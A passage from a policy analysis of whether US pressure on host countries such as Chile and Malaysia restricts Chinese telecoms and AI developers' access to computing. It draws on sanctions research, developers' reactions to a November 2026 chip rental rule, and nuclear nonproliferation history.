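Chile's foreign minister said that day that the project was at an early stage and that nobody had made a final decision. The minister did not mention that the ministry had signed a decree granting the concession in January and annulled it two days later, citing a technical error, as Xataka's *Chile aprobó un cable submarino directo a China* explains, drawing on Ortiz-Freuler's article. Between the signing and the annulment, the American embassy had urgently summoned Chilean officials. President Gabriel Boric later acknowledged that he had ordered the withdrawal after American threats. He had called the visa measures a surprise, but two of the officials told the *New York Times* that the government had known of the threat since January, according to Ex-Ante's *Cable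 chino* (2026).

So the threat had worked, at least for a time, before Washington imposed any penalty. Because the government had already given way, the penalties on its officials may have been meant for the next president. AFP's *The Chinese cable that could trip up Chile's new leader* quotes an analyst who read them as a warning to José Antonio Kast, a conservative friendly to Trump who took office on 11 March. China is also the main buyer of Chile's exports and took more than $38 billion of them in 2025. The Chinese Embassy in Chile's *U.S. Counteracts Chile's National Interests Again* condemned the American measures as disregard for Chile's sovereignty and accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on international telecommunications.

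Kast did not settle the question of the Chinese cable as quickly as Washington expected. On the day of his inauguration, the American ambassador declared the cable project over, though he added "we'll see". In April, Chile's defence ministry was still preparing an opinion on national security, according to Cooperativa's *Ministerio de Defensa mantiene el proyecto de cable chino* (2026). In July, the telecoms regulator was asking the Chinese company for more information, according to El Mostrador's *Cable China Express sigue en evaluación a cinco meses de crisis* (2026). In late September, Kast's minister Louis de Grange said the application was following its "natural course" and had no permits yet, according to CNN Chile's *Biministro De Grange confirma vigencia de proyecto de cable submarino chino* (2026).

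Washington had meanwhile relaxed the punishment by returning Muñoz's visa in August, after he pursued the matter himself, according to 24 Horas' *EE. UU. levanta sanción y devuelve visa al exministro Juan Carlos Muñoz* (2026). In November, BioBioChile's *El cable submarino chino queda fuera de las prioridades de la gira* (2026) reported that the cable was not a priority for Kast's tour of Asia.

American pressure has therefore produced a long delay but not a refusal. Delay may be enough, since China Mobile cannot lay a cable without a permit and Google's cable will probably open first. But if Kast or a later president signs the decree again, Washington will have to pressure Chile all over again.

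### How often sanctions and threats work

Political scientists have argued for decades about how often economic pressure succeeds. The best-known count is by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target met the sanctioning side's demands, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. By that test, 34 per cent of the episodes in their 2007 edition succeeded. The success rate was 51 per cent when the aim was a modest policy change and 31 per cent when it was regime change.

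In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had listed among its 115 cases. He accepted only five, or about 4 per cent of all cases. Of the other 35, he thought military force had settled 18, the target had never given way in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. Elliott replied that sanctions can help produce a result even when force matters too.

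Pressure on a host differs from most of the cases they argued over. Asking Malaysia to turn away some of its data centres' customers is a smaller demand than asking a dictator to resign, and Washington is not fighting Malaysia. The 51 per cent figure is probably a better starting point than Pape's 4 per cent, although Pape would have excluded many such episodes as trade disputes.

Both counts deal mainly with imposed sanctions. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that this misses most of the successes. A government that intends to give in does better to do so before sanctions begin, so the cases that reach that stage tend to involve stubborn targets. He found that when the United States made threats over economic and regulatory questions, targets conceded more often at the threat stage than after it imposed sanctions. The Threat and Imposition of Economic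 Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and colleagues compiled, includes threats that never led to sanctions. Its 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005 broadly support his argument.

Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that allies concede more readily than adversaries because they worry less that the other side will use a concession against them later. His argument fits the finding about American troops and Huawei, and it suggests that Washington will win concessions more easily from Britain or Japan than from Kazakhstan.

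### Why the public cases mislead

Researchers face a *selection problem* because the cases they notice are not typical. Suppose Washington wants 100 governments to avoid Huawei. Fifty do so without being asked, 40 because they never wanted Huawei and 10 because they expect trouble. Washington threatens the other 50, and 30 of them give in privately. It punishes the remaining 20, and four of those give in.

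Pressure changed the decisions of 44 (10 + 30 + 4) of the 60 governments that would otherwise have bought from Huawei, or 73 per cent. Newspaper readers see a success rate of only 20 per cent, because they see only the 20 punishments, four of which succeeded.

Chile shows how this happens within a single case. Anyone who started counting with the February visa measures would record a penalty followed by months of inconclusive review, and miss the permit Chile annulled in January. That episode became public only because the officials involved later talked about it.

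The problem can also make pressure look more effective than it is. Officials may avoid threatening governments that they expect to refuse, and they like to claim credit for decisions that hosts made for their own reasons. If an observer wrongly counted the 40 uninterested governments in the example as successes, the success rate would rise to 84 per cent. Hosts can also easily break private promises without anyone noticing, so counting promises will overstate how often compliance lasts.

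### The cases compared

| Case | Lever | Demand | Response | Durability by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 5G | Intelligence ties, then controls on Huawei's chips | Exclude Huawei | Ban in 2020 | In law since 2022, with removal due by end of 2027 |
| Germany, 5G | Intelligence ties | Exclude Huawei | Legal power in 2021, partial agreement in 2024 | Deadlines at end of 2026 and 2029 |
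| UAE, 5G | F-35 fighter jets | Remove Huawei | Suspended talks on the jets | No compliance to measure |
| UAE, AI (G42) | AI chips and Microsoft's investment | Cut Chinese ties | Removed Huawei and sold Chinese stakes | No known reversal, but few public checks |
| SeaMeWe-6 | Threat to sanction HMN, plus loans and grants | Choose SubCom | Switched supplier | Contract held, though Chinese carriers have other routes |
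| Chile–China cable | Private threats, then visa measures | Refuse the cable | Annulled the permit within two days | Application alive under a new president |
| Malaysia, government cloud | Warning about Ascend, then $50 million | Avoid Huawei | Disowned one project, considered Huawei again, then agreed to work with Washington | Choice of chips still open |
| Malaysia, data centres | Chip licences and Entity List | Stop diversion and obey the limits on Chinese tenants | Export permits, and a notice to operators | Too recent, with little known enforcement |
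| Kazakhstan | Draft threat of exclusion from Pax Silica | Leave China's AI organisation | Stayed in both | No compliance to measure |

These cases are well known because journalists or scholars documented them, so the proportion of successes among them is weak evidence of how often pressure works. The differences between the cases are more informative.

In its clearer successes, the United States controlled something the target could not easily get elsewhere. SeaMeWe-6's owners needed American technology companies as customers, and G42 needed American chips. By contrast, the Emirates could buy its fighters from France, and membership of Pax Silica offers Kazakhstan little it cannot get otherwise. Chinese pressure has met the same limit. Sweden kept its ban on Huawei because Ericsson could sell elsewhere, and South Korea kept its American missile-defence system.

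Pressure also worked better when the target could replace what it had to give up. British operators could buy from Ericsson or the Finnish company Nokia, and the cable's owners already had a bid from SubCom. Malaysia can buy American chips for its government cloud, but a landlord in Johor who loses ByteDance may find no other tenant of that size. Malaysia may therefore comply readily on the cloud but delay acting on the tenants.

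Timing mattered less than one would expect from Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence. The cable's owners changed supplier before anybody had made the cable, which was relatively easy. But Britain ordered its operators to remove equipment they had already installed, and G42 scrapped servers it had paid for. Britain made the removal bearable by allowing seven years, whereas BIS has given data centres with Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence.

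Washington has been less consistent in rewarding hosts that comply. Malaysia introduced its export permit in 2025 and still faced a licence requirement sixteen months later. Chile withdrew the permit for the cable, and its officials lost their visas anyway. Other hosts will have noticed both cases, and a government has reason to comply with a threat only if it expects to be better off for doing so.

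### Evidence that could decide the question

Some of the missing evidence will be available soon. German operators are due to remove Chinese parts from their core networks by the end of 2026, and an independent audit would show whether an agreement that took five years to reach has changed the equipment in use. Britain faces a similar test a year later. In Chile, a signed concession would show that the American success was temporary. A formal refusal would count as a lasting success if it survived the next change of government.

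For AI, the best test of compliance begins on 17 February 2027, when that 90-day period ends. If Malaysia enforces the limits, customer and power-use records should show ByteDance's share of the computing in Johor falling. Prosecutions or surprise inspections would be stronger evidence of enforcement than another notice to operators. Malaysia's compliance will be only nominal if ByteDance's name disappears from the contracts but the same machines run the same work for an unfamiliar company.

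Evidence about secret threats is the hardest to get. American diplomatic files could show how often officials asked a government to refuse a Chinese supplier, what they offered or threatened, and what happened next, but such files usually stay secret for decades. In the meantime, researchers could repeat Christie and colleagues' survey every year and record rules, enforcement and installed equipment separately. They could also track whether compliance changes as Huawei's chips improve. If hosts comply mainly because they need Nvidia's chips, their compliance should weaken once Huawei can offer a comparable chip in quantity, starting in countries without American troops.

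## Whether pressure on hosts deters AI developers

If Malaysia did everything Washington asked and ByteDance lost its servers in Johor, the company could abandon the model it was training there, finish it later, train it somewhere else, or pay more to train it on time. Officials could call any of these outcomes a success, but only abandonment is deterrence in the full sense, because only then has the developer decided not to do what Washington feared.

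The deterrent effect also depends on what the developer abandons. In November 2026 Moonshot gave up a $150 million contract for chips in Indonesia, but not its next flagship model, Kimi K4. Giving up the contract delays the model, or only moves the work on it if Moonshot finds the chips elsewhere.

A delay may be enough for an American official who wants to stay ahead of China. For someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence, a delay helps only if governments use the time, and moving the same training run from Johor to Madrid does not help.

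Higher prices alone are unlikely to stop the largest companies. Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026) cites a calculation that Tencent's lease from Oracle would have cost about $1.60 per chip per hour, compared with about $2.35 for an H100 on a one-year contract. At the higher rate, Tencent would have paid roughly $10.3 billion over five years instead of $7 billion, or about $660 million more each year. This comparison is rough because neither company disclosed which chips the lease covered. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it could have afforded the difference, though Moonshot has much less money to spare.

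### From the host to the developer

Pressure on a host deters a developer only if Washington presses the right host, the host acts, the developer loses something it cannot replace, and the developer foresees the loss early enough to choose differently. If each of these four steps had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all four would succeed only 24 per cent of the time.

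American officials can easily look in the wrong countries for advanced chips used by Chinese companies. In December 2025 Tencent was using Nvidia's B200 chips in a data centre near Osaka, according to Infobae. Japan is a close American ally and is not among the five countries that now need licences for advanced chips. The limit on renting to Chinese companies applies in Japan, but officials still have to identify the Chinese tenants.

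Hosts often promise more than they enforce, but several Chinese developers have lost computing without any host government doing much. Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease after American officials approached the company. Indonesia had made no formal public response to the November 2026 rule when Moonshot dropped its contract. Bankers began to reconsider a loan for Nvidia chips that the Singaporean company Aolani Cloud would use to serve ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The clearest effects on developers have come from American control over suppliers and from cautious lenders. These cases are weak evidence that pressing host governments adds much, though a host's help may still matter for finding tenants who hide behind shell companies.

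Whether a developer can replace the chips it loses depends on what it uses them for. Tencent told investors that its cloud revenue would not suffer much, because its cloud business mainly runs finished models and can do so on Chinese chips. But it expected training of its next model to slow, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

A developer that expects a restriction may also hurry instead of giving up, which can work against Washington. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that DeepSeek built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans took effect and could therefore keep training in China.

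More basically, the November 2026 rule is hard to call a deterrent. A threat deters when the target can avoid the penalty by behaving differently, but the rule applies to Moonshot because the company is Chinese. Moonshot would still need a licence for a large rented cluster even if it promised never to build a dangerous model. BIS could in principle grant licences in return for such promises, but it has shown no sign of wanting to. The rule works mainly by denying access to computing, so its effect depends on how much computing it takes away and for how long.

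### How much time a lost quarter costs

Suppose a developer's computing grows by a factor of *g* each year and it suddenly loses a quarter of its chips. It then has three quarters of its former computing and must grow by a factor of 4/3 to get back to where it was. In years, this takes

*t* = ln(4/3) ÷ ln *g*

If computing doubles every year, *t* is 0.288 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 0.415 years, or about five months. If it grows fivefold every year, *t* is 0.288 ÷ 1.609 ≈ 0.179 years, or about two months. The same loss delays a fast-growing company less because it replaces the chips sooner.

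This calculation assumes that growth continues at the old rate after the loss, which is optimistic for a developer whose growth depended on renting abroad. If nothing replaces the rented chips, the delay keeps growing. In the Institute for Progress's projection, China's computing nearly doubles during 2027. Without the rented chips, it would grow only from 3.6 million to 6 million H100 equivalents, a factor of 1.67. China would be about four and a half months behind its original path at the end of 2026 and about seven months behind a year later. ChinaTalk's model, which runs to the end of 2028, implies a delay of a little over ten months for a complete cutoff.

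Better training methods shorten the delay caused by losing computing. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, a developer that also doubles its hardware each year increases its effective computing sixfold, and makes up the loss of a quarter of its computing in about two months. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so the loss would probably also slow those improvements.

National averages also don't show how differently companies would fare. A person who knows Moonshot's operations expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if the company loses all its foreign computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the same person expects K4 around the middle of 2027 instead of around January. By the formula, a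 six-month delay corresponds to losing 29 per cent of a company's computing if that computing doubles each year, or 55 per cent if it grows fivefold. The higher figure seems more plausible for a young company that trains mostly abroad.

The source is anonymous and may have had reasons to overstate or understate the damage. Another person told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had also slowed Moonshot. If K4 comes out late, it will be hard to say how much of the delay the chip rule caused.

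### How developers behaved before the rule

An earlier American restriction helped create the Chinese business in South-East Asia that Washington later pressed host countries to restrict. In April 2025 Washington limited sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Alibaba and ByteDance then moved more of their training to places such as Singapore and Malaysia, Jacobs reports. The Institute for Security and Technology calls cloud-based access a "path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot import the chips.

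Some developers also tried to secure capacity early. According to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), Moonshot agreed to pay $75 million of its Indonesian contract in advance, about half the total, when 15 per cent is typical. The newspaper attributes this to Moonshot's demand for computing, but the landlord may also have wanted protection in case American rules ended the contract early. It is unknown whether Moonshot paid the deposit or could get it back.

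Tencent reserved capacity on a much larger scale. Its capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 166 billion yuan, more than twice the total for 2025. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said prepayments had made spending abnormally high in the second and third quarters and would decline now that the company had long-term contracts, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Some of the spending was on infrastructure in China, so the figures do not show how much Tencent spent to get ahead of American restrictions.

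Reserving computing capacity early may have given Chinese companies little protection. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said they would have less advanced computing "no matter when" they had begun leasing or building abroad, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Even contracts signed years earlier could fail if the data centre has no licence by the February deadline.

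Moonshot was also looking for other hosts before BIS released the rule. On 6 November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described its search for Nvidia chips at European neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Moonshot mostly wanted capacity for serving customers but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

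### Reactions since November 2026

Moonshot has since stepped up its search in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chip makers about using their processors for training, according to The Business Times. The limit on renting to Chinese companies would still apply in Europe, as it does to data centres everywhere outside the United States. An unlicensed operator in Spain could rent Moonshot only 222 B300s, probably too few to train K4.

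Developers could also lease computing power inside the United States, where the rule does not apply. The Straits Times doubts that large American cloud companies will take the risk, especially for Chinese companies that compete with them. According to industry insiders cited in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, Chinese firms were exploring access to American and European data centres through local companies with no obvious link to China. The insiders called such arrangements risky and thought clusters large enough for training would be hard to find. Leah Fahy of Capital Economics expects Congress's annual defence bill, due in December, to restrict China's remote access further.

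Some of the replacement may be happening illegally in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 B300 servers there. The servers would hold about 256 chips, slightly more than the limit for an unlicensed foreign data centre. Moonshot disputes the documents.

The largest companies are turning to Chinese suppliers. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 but may now move up to half of its budget for buying and renting them to domestic chips. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three has settled the amounts, because they want to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

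Other companies are getting by with less computing power. In mid-November, DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read to free more chips for training, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. The limit makes the chatbot less useful, but the next model may still arrive on time. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It instead released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters and a new design. The company says it performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. The safeguards against distillation caused part of GLM-5.5's delay, so the chip rule cannot explain all of it.

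| Response | Example | Likely outcome for the developer | Unknown in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve capacity early | Moonshot's 50 per cent deposit | Higher cost | Whether existing leases survive the February deadline |
| Find another host | Moonshot's search in Europe | Move, mainly for serving customers | Whether any operator has agreed |
| Lease in the United States | Inquiries through local companies | Move | Whether anyone has rented a large cluster |
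| Buy Chinese chips | Tencent's 2027 budget | Move home, probably with a delay | How much money moves, and whether suppliers can deliver |
| Expand less | Alibaba's review of its 20-gigawatt data-centre target | Partial abandonment | Whether Alibaba lowers the target |

Alibaba's review is the closest example of deterrence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company could reduce its long-term target, and sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. That would mean fewer data centres than planned, but no leading Chinese developer has announced it will stop building advanced models.

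It is too early to judge most of this. The deadline for landlords' existing customers has not yet passed, so many rented chips are probably still running. The forecasts for K4 and GLM-5.5 concern 2027, and most come from unnamed sources. Some company statements also conflict with later reporting. Tencent told investors that its capital spending would stay near its peak through 2027, but a source later told Reuters that the company's overall spending would fall.

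### What nuclear sanctions achieved

In the 1970s the United States tried to stop several countries from getting nuclear weapons by pressuring those countries and their suppliers. In 1974 India tested a bomb that used plutonium from a civilian research reactor. France was preparing to sell South Korea and Pakistan *reprocessing plants*, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel.

South Korea had begun secret weapons work after the United States withdrew 20,000 troops in 1971. American officials pressed France to drop the sale. They also threatened to block financing for a new South Korean reactor and, more seriously, to review the whole security relationship. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976. It still hosted about 40,000 American soldiers and could not easily replace them.

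Taiwan was just as dependent and also complied, but only temporarily. It promised in 1976 to stop reprocessing, and American officials made it dismantle equipment the following year. In the 1980s it secretly resumed work. A senior scientist defected in 1988 with evidence of the programme, and the United States then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor involved.

France backed out of the reprocessing deal with Pakistan in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan was also learning to enrich uranium, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it needed Pakistan's help. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The pressure on its supplier had delayed Pakistan, but it still built a bomb by switching from plutonium to uranium.

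These cases fit the argument of *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) that, since the late 1970s, American sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. Laws of 1976 and 1977 made the threat credible by requiring cuts in aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without adequate safeguards. Governments that relied on the United States for trade or protection had a great deal to lose and mostly did not pursue nuclear weapons, while those that did, such as North Korea, had much less to lose. States that were deterred do not appear in a count of imposed sanctions, which therefore contains mainly failures. The public cases of pressure over Huawei are misleading for the same reason.

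Miller's data cover when states began to seek nuclear weapons, the sanctions they faced and how much they depended on the United States. States started weapons programmes less often after the threat of sanctions became credible. The numbers are small, since only about thirty countries have ever seriously explored nuclear weapons and ten have built them. Sanctions are also not the only possible cause of the decline, because most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after it came into force in 1970 and the main nuclear suppliers began coordinating their export rules in 1975. Julia MacDonald still found Miller's emphasis on sanctions convincing and well supported in a roundtable on his later book held by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security.

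According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), countries with civilian nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek weapons, because their programmes attract monitoring and they have more to lose from sanctions. This is relevant to whether the United States should let a rival depend on its technology. A Chinese developer that rents a cluster in Johor is in a similar position to those countries, because an American supplier can learn something about what it is doing and can threaten to cut it off.

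The comparison is much less encouraging when applied to China's leading developers. Their programmes are already under way, and Miller finds that sanctions fail against such programmes. The United States also has no troops in China that it could threaten to withdraw, and the Chinese government wants its AI companies to succeed. In the 1970s the threats were aimed at the government that wanted the bomb, whereas Malaysia only hosts the computing that Chinese developers use. Miller's evidence may therefore be a better guide to whether Malaysia will keep Chinese companies out of its data centres than to whether ByteDance will stop training models.

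AI development is also harder to stop than a nuclear weapons programme. A country with half of the equipment needed to make plutonium may have no weapon, but a developer with half as many chips can still train a useful model and sell it. A bomb programme costs money for years before it produces anything, whereas AI companies earn revenue as they go. Nearly every large economy also wants AI for ordinary purposes. No treaty sets limits on AI development, and the United States wants China to fall behind while American companies continue.

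Deterrence in Miller's sense might work better on countries that have not started building frontier models. A Gulf government thinking of building its own would depend on American chips and perhaps on American protection. It could decide that the project was not worth a quarrel with Washington, and outsiders might never hear about it. At present, though, Washington is helping the Gulf states build large data centres, so it has little interest in threatening to withhold chips or protection.

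Miller (2019) also argues that governments should offer prompt and meaningful relief to countries that agree to restrain their nuclear programmes, and should sometimes put nuclear restraint ahead of other disputes. The November 2026 rule offers Chinese developers no such relief. If Washington wanted to discourage particular kinds of dangerous training, it could give more computing power to developers that accepted inspection, but this would conflict with its aim of slowing Chinese AI overall.

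### Whether pressure speeds up China's self-reliance

Critics of the controls argue that cutting off Chinese developers will lead China to build good chips sooner, and that Washington will then lose its influence over those developers. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang has long said that China should stay dependent on American technology. He has a commercial interest, but Lau also expects the rule to speed up Chinese chip development.

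Supporters of controls answer that China had already made this choice. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese leaders had decided they could not depend on the democratic world's technology. Beijing's actions support his claim. In August 2025 Chinese authorities told companies to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI chips, and they later barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. In November 2025 Beijing also reportedly banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Before BIS released its rule, Guangdong officials visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026).

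Kuiken is right about the government's aim, but that does not show how fast Chinese companies would have followed. They kept choosing Nvidia when they could, and renting in Malaysia let them avoid both Beijing's and Washington's restrictions. Tencent still planned to spend 30 billion yuan on Nvidia in 2027, more than a year after the authorities told companies to stop ordering. If Tencent now moves half of that, about $2.2 billion, to Chinese suppliers, the American rule will have caused a shift in spending that Beijing's pressure had not.

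More orders will not quickly produce more chips, because Chinese factories already cannot meet demand. The Straits Times reports that TSMC is steering Chinese designers towards much older manufacturing processes. In the next year or two, the extra money may raise the price of Ascend chips more than it increases their supply. Rui Ma, who founded the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter limits on access could make companies take domestic chips more seriously but expects progress to "take a while".

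The longer-term effect could be larger. When Tencent trains models on Chinese chips, its engineers find faults in the chips and write software for them, and its purchases give the manufacturer steady revenue. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes a pattern of American officials underestimating China's ability to get around technical limits, most dramatically in 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made processor than the controls were meant to allow.

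Burnham and Lazarow (2025) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, also propose restricting the chip-design software, packaging equipment and high-bandwidth memory that help China make its own chips. This would answer the critics more directly than policing data centres in Johor, because it would slow China's development of replacement chips as well as its rental of computing power abroad. But Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to adopt matching rules, so Washington would have to press another group of countries that have their own industries to protect.

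Pressure probably speeds up the adoption of Chinese chips, but the shortage of memory and manufacturing capacity limits how much this helps in the near term. Washington also loses some influence when it carries out the threat. Tencent might accept conditions today to keep its foreign servers, but once it has rewritten its training software for Ascend, an offer to let it back into Malaysian data centres will be worth much less to it.
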